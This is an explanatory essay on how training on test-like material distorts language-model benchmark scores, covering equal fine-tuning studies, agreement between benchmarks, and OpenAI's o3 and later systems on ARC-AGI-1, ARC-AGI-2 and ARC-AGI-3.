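Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that developers train on the test task when they use knowledge of a test to decide how to train a model. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to see any questions from the test. For example, the developers of Qwen added question-and-answer material to their training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by checking which mixes raised benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard this as cheating. Such training may well make a model more useful, but it gives some models more practice than others.

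The study covered 56 base models, which had not yet had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because developers began to report training on test-like material at about that time.
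2. They tested all the models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.
3. They fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.
4. They tested the models again.

Models that use more computation in training usually score higher, so the researchers compared newer and older models at the same amount of computation. They fitted the equation

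A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the score it would get by guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the extra training, the gap was half a point on each, too small to distinguish from chance. The older models gained much more from this training, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

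To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the same kind of lead on purpose. They trained copies of some older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they then trained both groups further on the same material, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Newer models could still be better than older ones. Many had used more computation in training, and some needed much less to run. Llama 3 8B, for instance, roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which was almost nine times its size and had taken a similar amount of computation to train.

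### Did the newer models know more?

A model could score better on a knowledge test because it contains more knowledge or because it is better at answering multiple-choice questions. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of MMLU without changing the questions. Normally a model sees four options and picks one. In the other format, the model doesn't see the options, and the tester checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than 1.

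The reverse happened on two benchmarks that normally use the second format, one about school science and one about common sense. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on the science benchmark and 11 on the common-sense one. Memorised answers could hardly explain a lead that appears and disappears with the format.

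This is strong evidence that practice with the format produced most of the lead on MMLU. The case is weaker for GSM8K, where the researchers had no such check. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up by getting better at mathematics. The newer models could also have actually been better at school mathematics, because their developers had trained them on more of it.

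Lack of practice can also make a model look worse than it is. Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing on either test. After practice, they did about as well as other families trained with the same amount of computation. On MMLU, older models generally began to beat guessing only above a certain amount of computation, and practice on 64,000 examples reduced that amount to about a twentieth. A tester who relied on the scores from before practice would have concluded that the smaller models could not do the task.

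### Benchmarks chosen to avoid contamination

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard in June 2024, partly because of contamination. It considered two of the new benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, safe from contamination for the time being. GPQA's publishers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was too new for models at the time to have learned it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the new benchmarks, using the same practice material as before.

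| Benchmark | What it tests | Newer models' lead, in points | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | Specialist science | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | Harder mathematics | 1.6 | 1.3 |

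The newer models led on both GPQA and MuSR, but the lead vanished once all the models were given the same training. Keeping the questions secret or using new ones had therefore not removed the effect of preparation.

On MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, a statistically significant gap remained. Most of the practice questions had four options, whereas those in MMLU Pro have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro's options to four, equal training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Equal practice works only if it is close enough to the test, which testers have to judge. If a gap remains, the newer models may be better or the practice may have been unsuitable.

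### How far benchmarks agree

If uneven practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions.

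They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ. Two benchmarks agree on a pair of models if they rank the same model higher. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs on which the benchmarks agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.52 before the training, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs, and 0.76 afterwards, or 88 per cent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

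Before the training, benchmarks on the same subject did not agree especially well. The two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.55, hardly above the average for all subjects, so a buyer looking for a model good at mathematics could have reached different conclusions depending on which one they used. After the training, the τ between them rose to 0.84.

The study's choice of benchmarks may make the agreement between them look somewhat stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with practice. They also left out one whose initial ranking conflicted with nearly all the others, a conflict they attributed to an unusual prompt. These exclusions were reasonable, but a benchmark that measures something different could also look like an anomaly.

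### The case for a single test

If all scores rise and fall together, one test is enough to rank the models. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This total, called the first component, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation before equal training and 86 per cent afterwards. Among the Qwen models alone, it rose from 74 to 93 per cent.

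Earlier studies, including one by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, interpreted the first component as general capability and the smaller ones as more specific abilities, such as reasoning or programming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components may partly reflect which tasks a model has practised. If so, models' abilities would be less varied than their benchmark scores suggest.

They also found a single measure that requires no exam, a language model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The researchers measured it on encyclopaedia articles, online forum questions and research abstracts from 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78, slightly better than the benchmarks agreed with one another. This is the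 study's best evidence for using a single test, because the texts could not have been in the models' training data. The result was much weaker, with an average τ of 0.51, for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use.

### A general factor among models

Other researchers have found a strong common factor without giving models equal practice. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac examined whether benchmark scores correlate as human test scores do. They argued that a reliable general factor would justify giving each model an overall score, and would be evidence of abilities that extend beyond narrow tasks. Their factor had an average loading of .81 and accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language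 model evaluations* (2026). In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

Two other studies found somewhat higher figures. One analysis of about 5,000 models on six benchmarks attributed 79 per cent of the variation to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent. All ten benchmarks had loadings above .76 on this factor. The paper interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

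*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning instead of a single factor. The factors were related, but the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was only .51. The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, benchmarks and statistical methods.

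Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether the common factor indicates intelligence or achievement. Achievement is what a test-taker has already learned. Companies with more money and computing power can teach their models more of everything, so scores on different tests would rise together even if skill at one task didn't help with another. Zhang and colleagues found that the first component of their scores closely followed the amount of computation used in training, which fits either explanation.

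### Comparing models of similar size

The common factor is also less useful for choosing between similar models. The 61 models in the ranking study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will put a very large model ahead of a very small one. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the benchmarks agreed much less.

| Size, in billions of parameters | Average τ before equal training | Average τ after |
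|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks ranked only 64 per cent of model pairs in the same order even after equal training, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is random, because similar models have similar scores.

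The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how widely the tested models vary in size. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a common part, which depends on size, and a part specific to that benchmark. If the common part has a standard deviation of 15 points across models and the specific part has one of 5, two benchmarks will correlate at 225/(225 + 25), or .9. If we test only models of similar size, so that the common part also has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation falls to 25/(25 + 25), or .5, even though the benchmarks and the individual models are the same as before.

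In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) object to such population-based methods because the estimate of one system's ability can change when researchers add other systems to the comparison, and the population of AI systems changes constantly. They prefer to estimate a system's abilities from its own results, by varying what each task demands and seeing where the system starts to fail.

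They tried this on 68 programs from a competition in which a simulated animal has to find a reward. Some rewards were small and hard to see, and others were far away. The researchers used 69 tasks to estimate each program's vision and navigation. The two were correlated, but several programs in the middle of the ranking were noticeably better at one. The researchers modelled performance as the product of the two abilities, because good navigation is no help to a program that cannot see the reward. Suppose one program has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a typical reward and a 50 per cent chance of reaching it, and another has the reverse. Both succeed 45 per cent of the time, but the first will do much better if the reward is close and small. A single score would not show this difference, even if vision and navigation correlated strongly across all 68 programs.

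### Skill profiles on unfamiliar benchmarks

A profile of separate abilities is useful only if it predicts results on new tasks. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built detailed profiles from the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 questions. The questions came from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. A language model listed the skills each question needed, and software grouped them into 100 skills. A statistical model then estimated how well each tested model had mastered each skill.

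The researchers used the profiles to predict each model's score on new questions from each of the same five benchmarks, and across all five the predictions correlated .989 with the actual scores. To test the profiles on unfamiliar benchmarks, they removed MuSR and IFEval from the training data, estimated the profiles from the other three, and tried to predict the answers to the 1,292 removed questions.

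The predictions were no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.469. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For new questions from familiar benchmarks, the AUC had been 0.72.

The method may have failed on the two unfamiliar benchmarks mainly because it misjudged how hard their questions were. In a separate experiment on 200 models, Arda and colleagues calculated the AUC for each model. It averaged 0.68 when they gave every model the same average profile, and only 0.69 when they used all of a model's answers to 7,618 questions. Most of the success at predicting answers therefore came from judging which questions were hard.

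The researchers also tested the profiles more directly by using them to choose, for each question, the model most likely to answer correctly. They compared this with choosing a model at random and with always using the model that scored best on the training questions.

| Benchmark left out | Random model | Best model on the training questions | Model chosen by skill profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 41.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
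| IFEval | 43.7% | 73.1% | 41.0% |

The profiles still worked on MuSR, where 82 per cent of the skills also appear in BBH, but they did no better than the best single model. On IFEval they did slightly worse than a random choice. Fourteen of IFEval's 62 skills had no training questions, but those skills affect only 23 per cent of its questions, so the missing training questions cannot explain the whole failure.

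On IFEval, a single score was more useful than a detailed profile. The model with the best score on the training questions answered 73 per cent of the unfamiliar ones correctly, far above the average model, while the 100 separate skills gave no useful guidance. This is only one model and one benchmark, but it is what we would expect from the general factor. A strong overall score can predict success on a new benchmark even when nobody can say which skills the benchmark requires.

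### What equal training measures

Zhang and colleagues say that testing models after equal training measures their potential, meaning how well they can do after training, and that ordinary testing is still the way to find out whether a model is ready to use. Potential matters to a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records. Someone who wants help with a tax form today should look at the ordinary score, regardless of how the model was trained.

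The method also excludes many of the most important models, because some commercial developers don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developers are at fault. That may be fair, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether a leading model is generally intelligent. The largest model in either Tübingen study had 70 billion parameters, and much more capable models have since replaced all the ones tested.

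Many newer benchmarks also come without training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need them. The method made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks considerably more similar. Testers would still need enough access to a model to train it.

A more serious objection is that equal training may hide the differences that a test of general intelligence should find. Suppose two models score 80 and 40 per cent on a test, and both score 85 per cent after practising on 50,000 examples. The scores after training don't show why the first model did better before it. That model may have already practised similar questions, in which case equal training removed an unfair advantage. Or it may have worked out what to do without having seen anything like the test, in which case equal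 training removed the evidence that it was more general.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of each of the 61 models for each of the 24 benchmarks, and ranked each version only on the benchmark it had trained for. The high agreement between benchmarks after training therefore shows that a model that makes a good specialist in one subject tends to make a good one in others. They did not test whether a single trained system could do well on all 24 benchmarks, but the four-test question on Metaculus requires one unified system to pass every test.

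Testers could learn more by recording scores after different amounts of practice, such as none, ten examples and a thousand. A model that needs ten examples to reach 80 per cent is a better learner than one that needs 50,000, if neither had a head start. Testers can't rule out a head start with familiar exams, because a model that has already practised the format will seem to learn it quickly.

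## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: OpenAI's o3 on two successive puzzle tests

One way to rule out a head start is to set tasks that nobody has practised. Chollet published a set of puzzles with this aim in 2019. Each has its own rule, which the test-taker has to work out from a few examples. In December 2024 an unreleased version of o3, an OpenAI model, solved 76 to 88 per cent of the test puzzles, depending on how much computing power it used. The version that OpenAI released four months later solved about 3 per cent of a newer set. The drop suggests that success on the first set did not carry over to the second, but the two versions of o3 were different systems, and the designers had built the newer puzzles to be hard for AI.

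### Measuring learning instead of skill

Chollet argues that developers can raise a program's skill at any task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With enough data, this program could play any video game well while hardly generalising. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

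He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

The full formula also gives more weight to the tasks that the tester considers more valuable.

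Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Chollet measures it with the shortest computer program that does the task well enough in the test. Suppose this program is 100 lines long, and a programmer who already had the untrained system and the shortest program that scores perfectly on the practice material might still have to write 40 of those lines. The difficulty is 0.4. Built-in knowledge is the share of the 100 lines that the system contains before any training. Experience is the amount of useful new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale.

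For example, suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both start with built-in knowledge of 0.3. One needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The other needs experience of 0.7 and scores 0.4/1.0, or 0.40. If a program contains the whole solution from the start, as Deep Blue does for chess, the task's difficulty is zero because nothing more has to be written, and the program scores zero however well it performs.

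No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so testers cannot calculate Chollet's measure exactly for a real system. Chollet offers it as a guide to research and test design and does not claim it is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the measure but doubts that efficient learning is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence. An experienced doctor who is slow to pick up new games can still solve problems that a quick student cannot. If general intelligence includes both existing skill and efficient learning, Chollet's measure covers only the learning.

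The measure explains why he wants tasks to be new to the developers as well as the system, since developers who know a task can build its solution into the system. He also asks test designers to list all the knowledge a test assumes, require no more practice than a person could get, and avoid tasks for which anyone can generate unlimited practice material.

### The puzzles

Chollet called his set of puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it later became ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The test-taker gets another input and has to produce the output from scratch, including its size. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Test-takers now get two attempts, down from three in 2019.

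People see coloured squares, but language models usually receive the grids as numbers. This made-up puzzle is similar to one of Chollet's:

```
            Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input       0 0 0 0 0      0 3 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
            6 0 0 0 3      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      3 0 0 0 6
            0 0 0 0 0      0 6 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0

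Output      0 0 0 0 0      0 3 0 0 0
            0 0 0 6 3      0 6 0 0 0          ?
            0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

In both examples, the 6 moves in a straight line until it touches the 3, so the third row of the answer is 3 6 0 0 0 and the other rows are empty.

The puzzles require no language or knowledge of facts. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. It includes understanding that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and being able to count small numbers of things and compare shapes and positions.

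The 2019 set had 400 training puzzles, 400 public test puzzles and 200 private ones. Chollet meant the training puzzles as a mock test, and possibly as a way to teach a program the core knowledge. He did not expect practice to improve people's scores, but he noted that this would need to be checked.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97 and 98 per cent of them. Among language models, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024, even though the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and were probably in GPT-4o's training data.

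Programs built for the puzzles did better. Some solved up to half of them by trying enormous numbers of possible rules, and by late 2024 a large combination of competition entries could solve 81 per cent of the private set. A program can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-1 without having general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Researchers could check this by measuring how closely success on the test correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks, which is on Chollet's own list of requirements.

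### The scores of December 2024

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that maintains the puzzles and runs a yearly competition. OpenAI invited it to test o3 before release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results. ARC Prize used the 400 public test puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. o3 ran either 6 or 1,024 times on each puzzle. The table also includes the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

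| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 runs | 75.7% | 82.8% | – |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 runs | 87.5% | 91.5% | – |
| Released, April 2025 | Low | 41% | – | 1.9% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium | 53% | – | 2.9% |

The preview did slightly better on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones, but there were only 100 semi-private puzzles, so the gaps of four and seven points could be due to chance.

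ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but wrote that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 runs, the o3 preview failed about 9 per cent of the puzzles in the public set.

ARC Prize later estimated that the scores cost $26 per semi-private puzzle at 6 runs each and $4,560 at 1,024, whereas it had paid people about $5 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Under Chollet's formula, a high computing cost does not in itself mean low intelligence, because the formula counts information, not computing power, though he mentions that testers could add computing costs. The benchmark score is the percentage of puzzles solved, with no adjustment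 for cost, built-in knowledge or experience.

### Was it improper to train on the puzzles?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training set, which would be about 300 puzzles, but gave no further details. ARC Prize reported this alongside the scores and said it had not yet tested a version without that training.

The charge of cheating is weak. The training set exists for test-takers to use, and Chollet assumes in his paper that they have access to all of it. It contains no test puzzles, and each test puzzle has a different rule. A keen person could also work through three hundred puzzles for practice. GPT-4o's score of 5 per cent suggests that exposure to the public puzzles was not enough to do well.

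The training still makes the score harder to interpret. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out that, under Chollet's theory, a solver should not need much training specific to the domain or the task. Most people can do the puzzles without having seen one before, whereas the preview had at least been trained on the grids, the colours and the kinds of rule that designers like to use. OpenAI also did not say how it used the 300 puzzles, and a developer can turn a few hundred into many thousands by varying them. Chollet had chosen puzzles that he thought would be unsuited to this, but the team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated ones.

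Preparation may have raised the preview's score by an unknown amount, although the score did not come from using forbidden material. Testing the same model with and without the training would have measured the effect.

The wording of the disclosure also changed. In April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* said that the training had included 75 per cent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant the whole public dataset, o3 could have trained on some of the public test puzzles, and its scores of 82.8 and 91.5 per cent on them would be poor evidence. The semi-private scores would be less affected. The December wording is more specific and probably more reliable.

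### The released version and ARC-AGI-2

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. It scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the medium setting it returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Correct answers to all seven would have raised its score to 60 per cent. At the high setting it answered only 37 puzzles, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because models tend to finish the easy puzzles first.

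The fall from 75.7 to 53 per cent may not be due only to the lack of direct training on ARC-AGI. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released model on the puzzles, but it also confirmed that this was a different model, with less computing power available for each answer. The released model could also take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Any of these changes could have affected the score. ARC Prize also thought the released model had probably had some indirect exposure to the puzzles, because they are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* advises caution about results from unreleased models. This is reasonable, because customers could not buy the system that had scored 87.5 per cent.

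ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but has more complicated rules. For instance, several rules may apply at once, or a shape may stand for something else. ARC Prize had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30 per cent on it, even with a lot of computing power. The released version of o3 scored 1.9 per cent at the low setting and 2.9 per cent at the medium one.

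The fall from 87.5 to about 3 per cent therefore reflects a change of model as well as a change of test. The released version of o3, at the medium setting, scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is still a very large drop.

### What does the drop prove?

The ARC-AGI series is a case of serial testing. Its designers build each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, and replace it when AI catches up. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do. In practice, ARC Prize proposes to recognise AGI when its designers can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

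Scores will nearly always drop on a new version built this way. Suppose designers write 1,000 puzzles that people find easy, and the best current system solves 800. If they publish only the 200 it failed, its score falls from 80 per cent to zero, although the system has not changed. The same selection exaggerates later progress. A newer system that solves those 800 puzzles and 100 more raises the score from 80 to 90 per cent on the full set, but from zero to 50 per cent on the published test.

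Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3 existed, so ARC Prize could not have aimed the whole set at that model. But the designers wanted puzzles that were hard for AI, and early tests had shown that o3 would struggle. Its score was therefore likely to drop between the two tests, whether it got its ARC-AGI-1 score by reasoning or by practising the format.

The usual correction is to subtract the drop in scores among people who prepared for neither test. The human scores of 97 and 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 come from only two people. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker solved 60 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The two groups are too different to calculate the drop, but the figures suggest that the second test was harder for people too. Chollet and colleagues call ARC-AGI-2 easy for humans because at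 least two people solved each puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each one, so a puzzle could qualify even if most of them failed to solve it.

Another model with about the same score as o3 on ARC-AGI-1 also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from July 2026, at 53.5 per cent on the first test and 10.3 per cent on the second, a drop of more than 40 points. It did somewhat better than o3 on the second test, perhaps because its developers had had more than a year to train on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A large drop was evidently normal for models at that level, so o3's drop is little evidence of anything peculiar to o3.

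Ordinary people solved 60 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without training, while o3 solved almost none. In spring 2025, therefore, o3 lacked an ability that people have, which is a good reason to deny that it had human-level general intelligence. But the low score does not show that o3 had solved the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by memory or tricks, because it could have solved them without either and still failed a harder test.

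New versions of a test are useful because old ones stop distinguishing between models. By late November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's results had the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5 per cent, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 89.2 to 95.8 per cent. The two tests can also rank models differently. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored seven points higher than xAI's Grok 4.6 on the first test and nearly seven points lower on the second.

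The rule for declaring AGI could exclude a system that is generally intelligent. A system with one lasting weakness, such as reading cluttered pictures, could fail an endless supply of tasks that people find easy. Chollet points out that human intelligence is specialised too. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and when they have to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than a very simple program. Anyone could build a series of tests that are easy for machines and hard for people, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

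If designers ran out of such tasks, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence, because it would cover every task they could think of rather than a fixed list. But the rule doesn't establish when a system has passed, since a designer with no ideas today may have one next month.

### The colour code

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, says it should be impossible to prepare for any of the tasks. By the end of that year, the test's designers had evidence that models were being prepared for the format.

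While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's written reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI uses these colours for those numbers, but the model's instructions had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, only grids of numbers like the ones in the example above. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training data had included so much ARC-AGI material that it could recognise the format without being told.

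The quotation suggests that the model was trained on material about ARC-AGI, but it does not show that the model had seen a private puzzle. Knowing that 3 means green does not help anyone solve a puzzle, and the quotation does not show how much, if at all, the training raised the model's score.

A private test set protects against memorised answers, but ARC Prize thinks a reasoning model can still overfit, adapting too closely to its training material, if the private puzzles are very similar to the public ones. ARC Prize believed this was happening with both versions, by accident or on purpose, but could not say how much overfitting had raised the scores. New mathematics problems in an old format have the same limitation.

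The finding also complicates comparisons with people. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like his should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A language model trained on much of the internet, including ARC-AGI puzzles, has far more than a young child's knowledge of objects and numbers, which is all the test assumes. By that rule, its score is not directly comparable with a person's, even if every private puzzle has stayed private.

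Testers could estimate the effect by changing the format. Randomly swapping the numbers that stand for colours would show whether a model depends on the usual code, but the rules would stay the same, so a well-practised model might score almost as well. Testing the same core knowledge in a different kind of task would reveal more. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with interactive games.

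### ARC-AGI-2 in late 2026

Models took about 15 months to get from o3's 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 to more than 90 per cent.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% |
| Late 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% (private set) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
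| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% (private set) |

GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent in ARC Prize's results, far above the average person's 60 per cent. OpenAI did not build the model to solve grid puzzles, and the model also writes software and answers questions about medicine. A high score from such a model is better evidence of general intelligence than the same score from a program that only solves such puzzles. But ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles to the companies' servers, so it cannot rule out a leak.

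Leaks are much less of a worry in the competition, where programs have no internet access and the final puzzles are fully private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams beat the target. Chen's win earned the competition's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

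The drawback is that competitors build their systems for these puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that reached 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It starts from an open language model, which Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model work separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs that might express the rule. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also used the system's recorded attempts for further training. Frieder credits the score to many such choices rather than to any single one.

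A much simpler program shows how much a solver can gain from knowledge of the format. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the program, which has no neural network and relies on hand-written versions of the core knowledge ideas. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. That is more than four times o3's percentage on the semi-private set, although the program has none of o3's other abilities.

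Leaked answers do not easily explain the high scores of late 2026, because Chen's system did nearly as well as GPT-6.2 on puzzles that had never left ARC Prize's control. Practice with the format may still explain part of both systems' scores, since the private puzzles resemble the public ones. ARC Prize will not use ARC-AGI-2 in its official competition again.

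## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, very different scores

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its tasks are small video games without instructions, so practice with the older grid puzzles should help much less. About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the same hidden games in two different harnesses and scored 62.7 per cent in one and 99.9 per cent in the other. One harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the other kept it.

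### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only in response to a move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

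ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the games test: exploring to gather information, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The two earlier tests gave the player all the information at the start, so exploring was unnecessary.

Like the earlier puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that games were not near copies of each other. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

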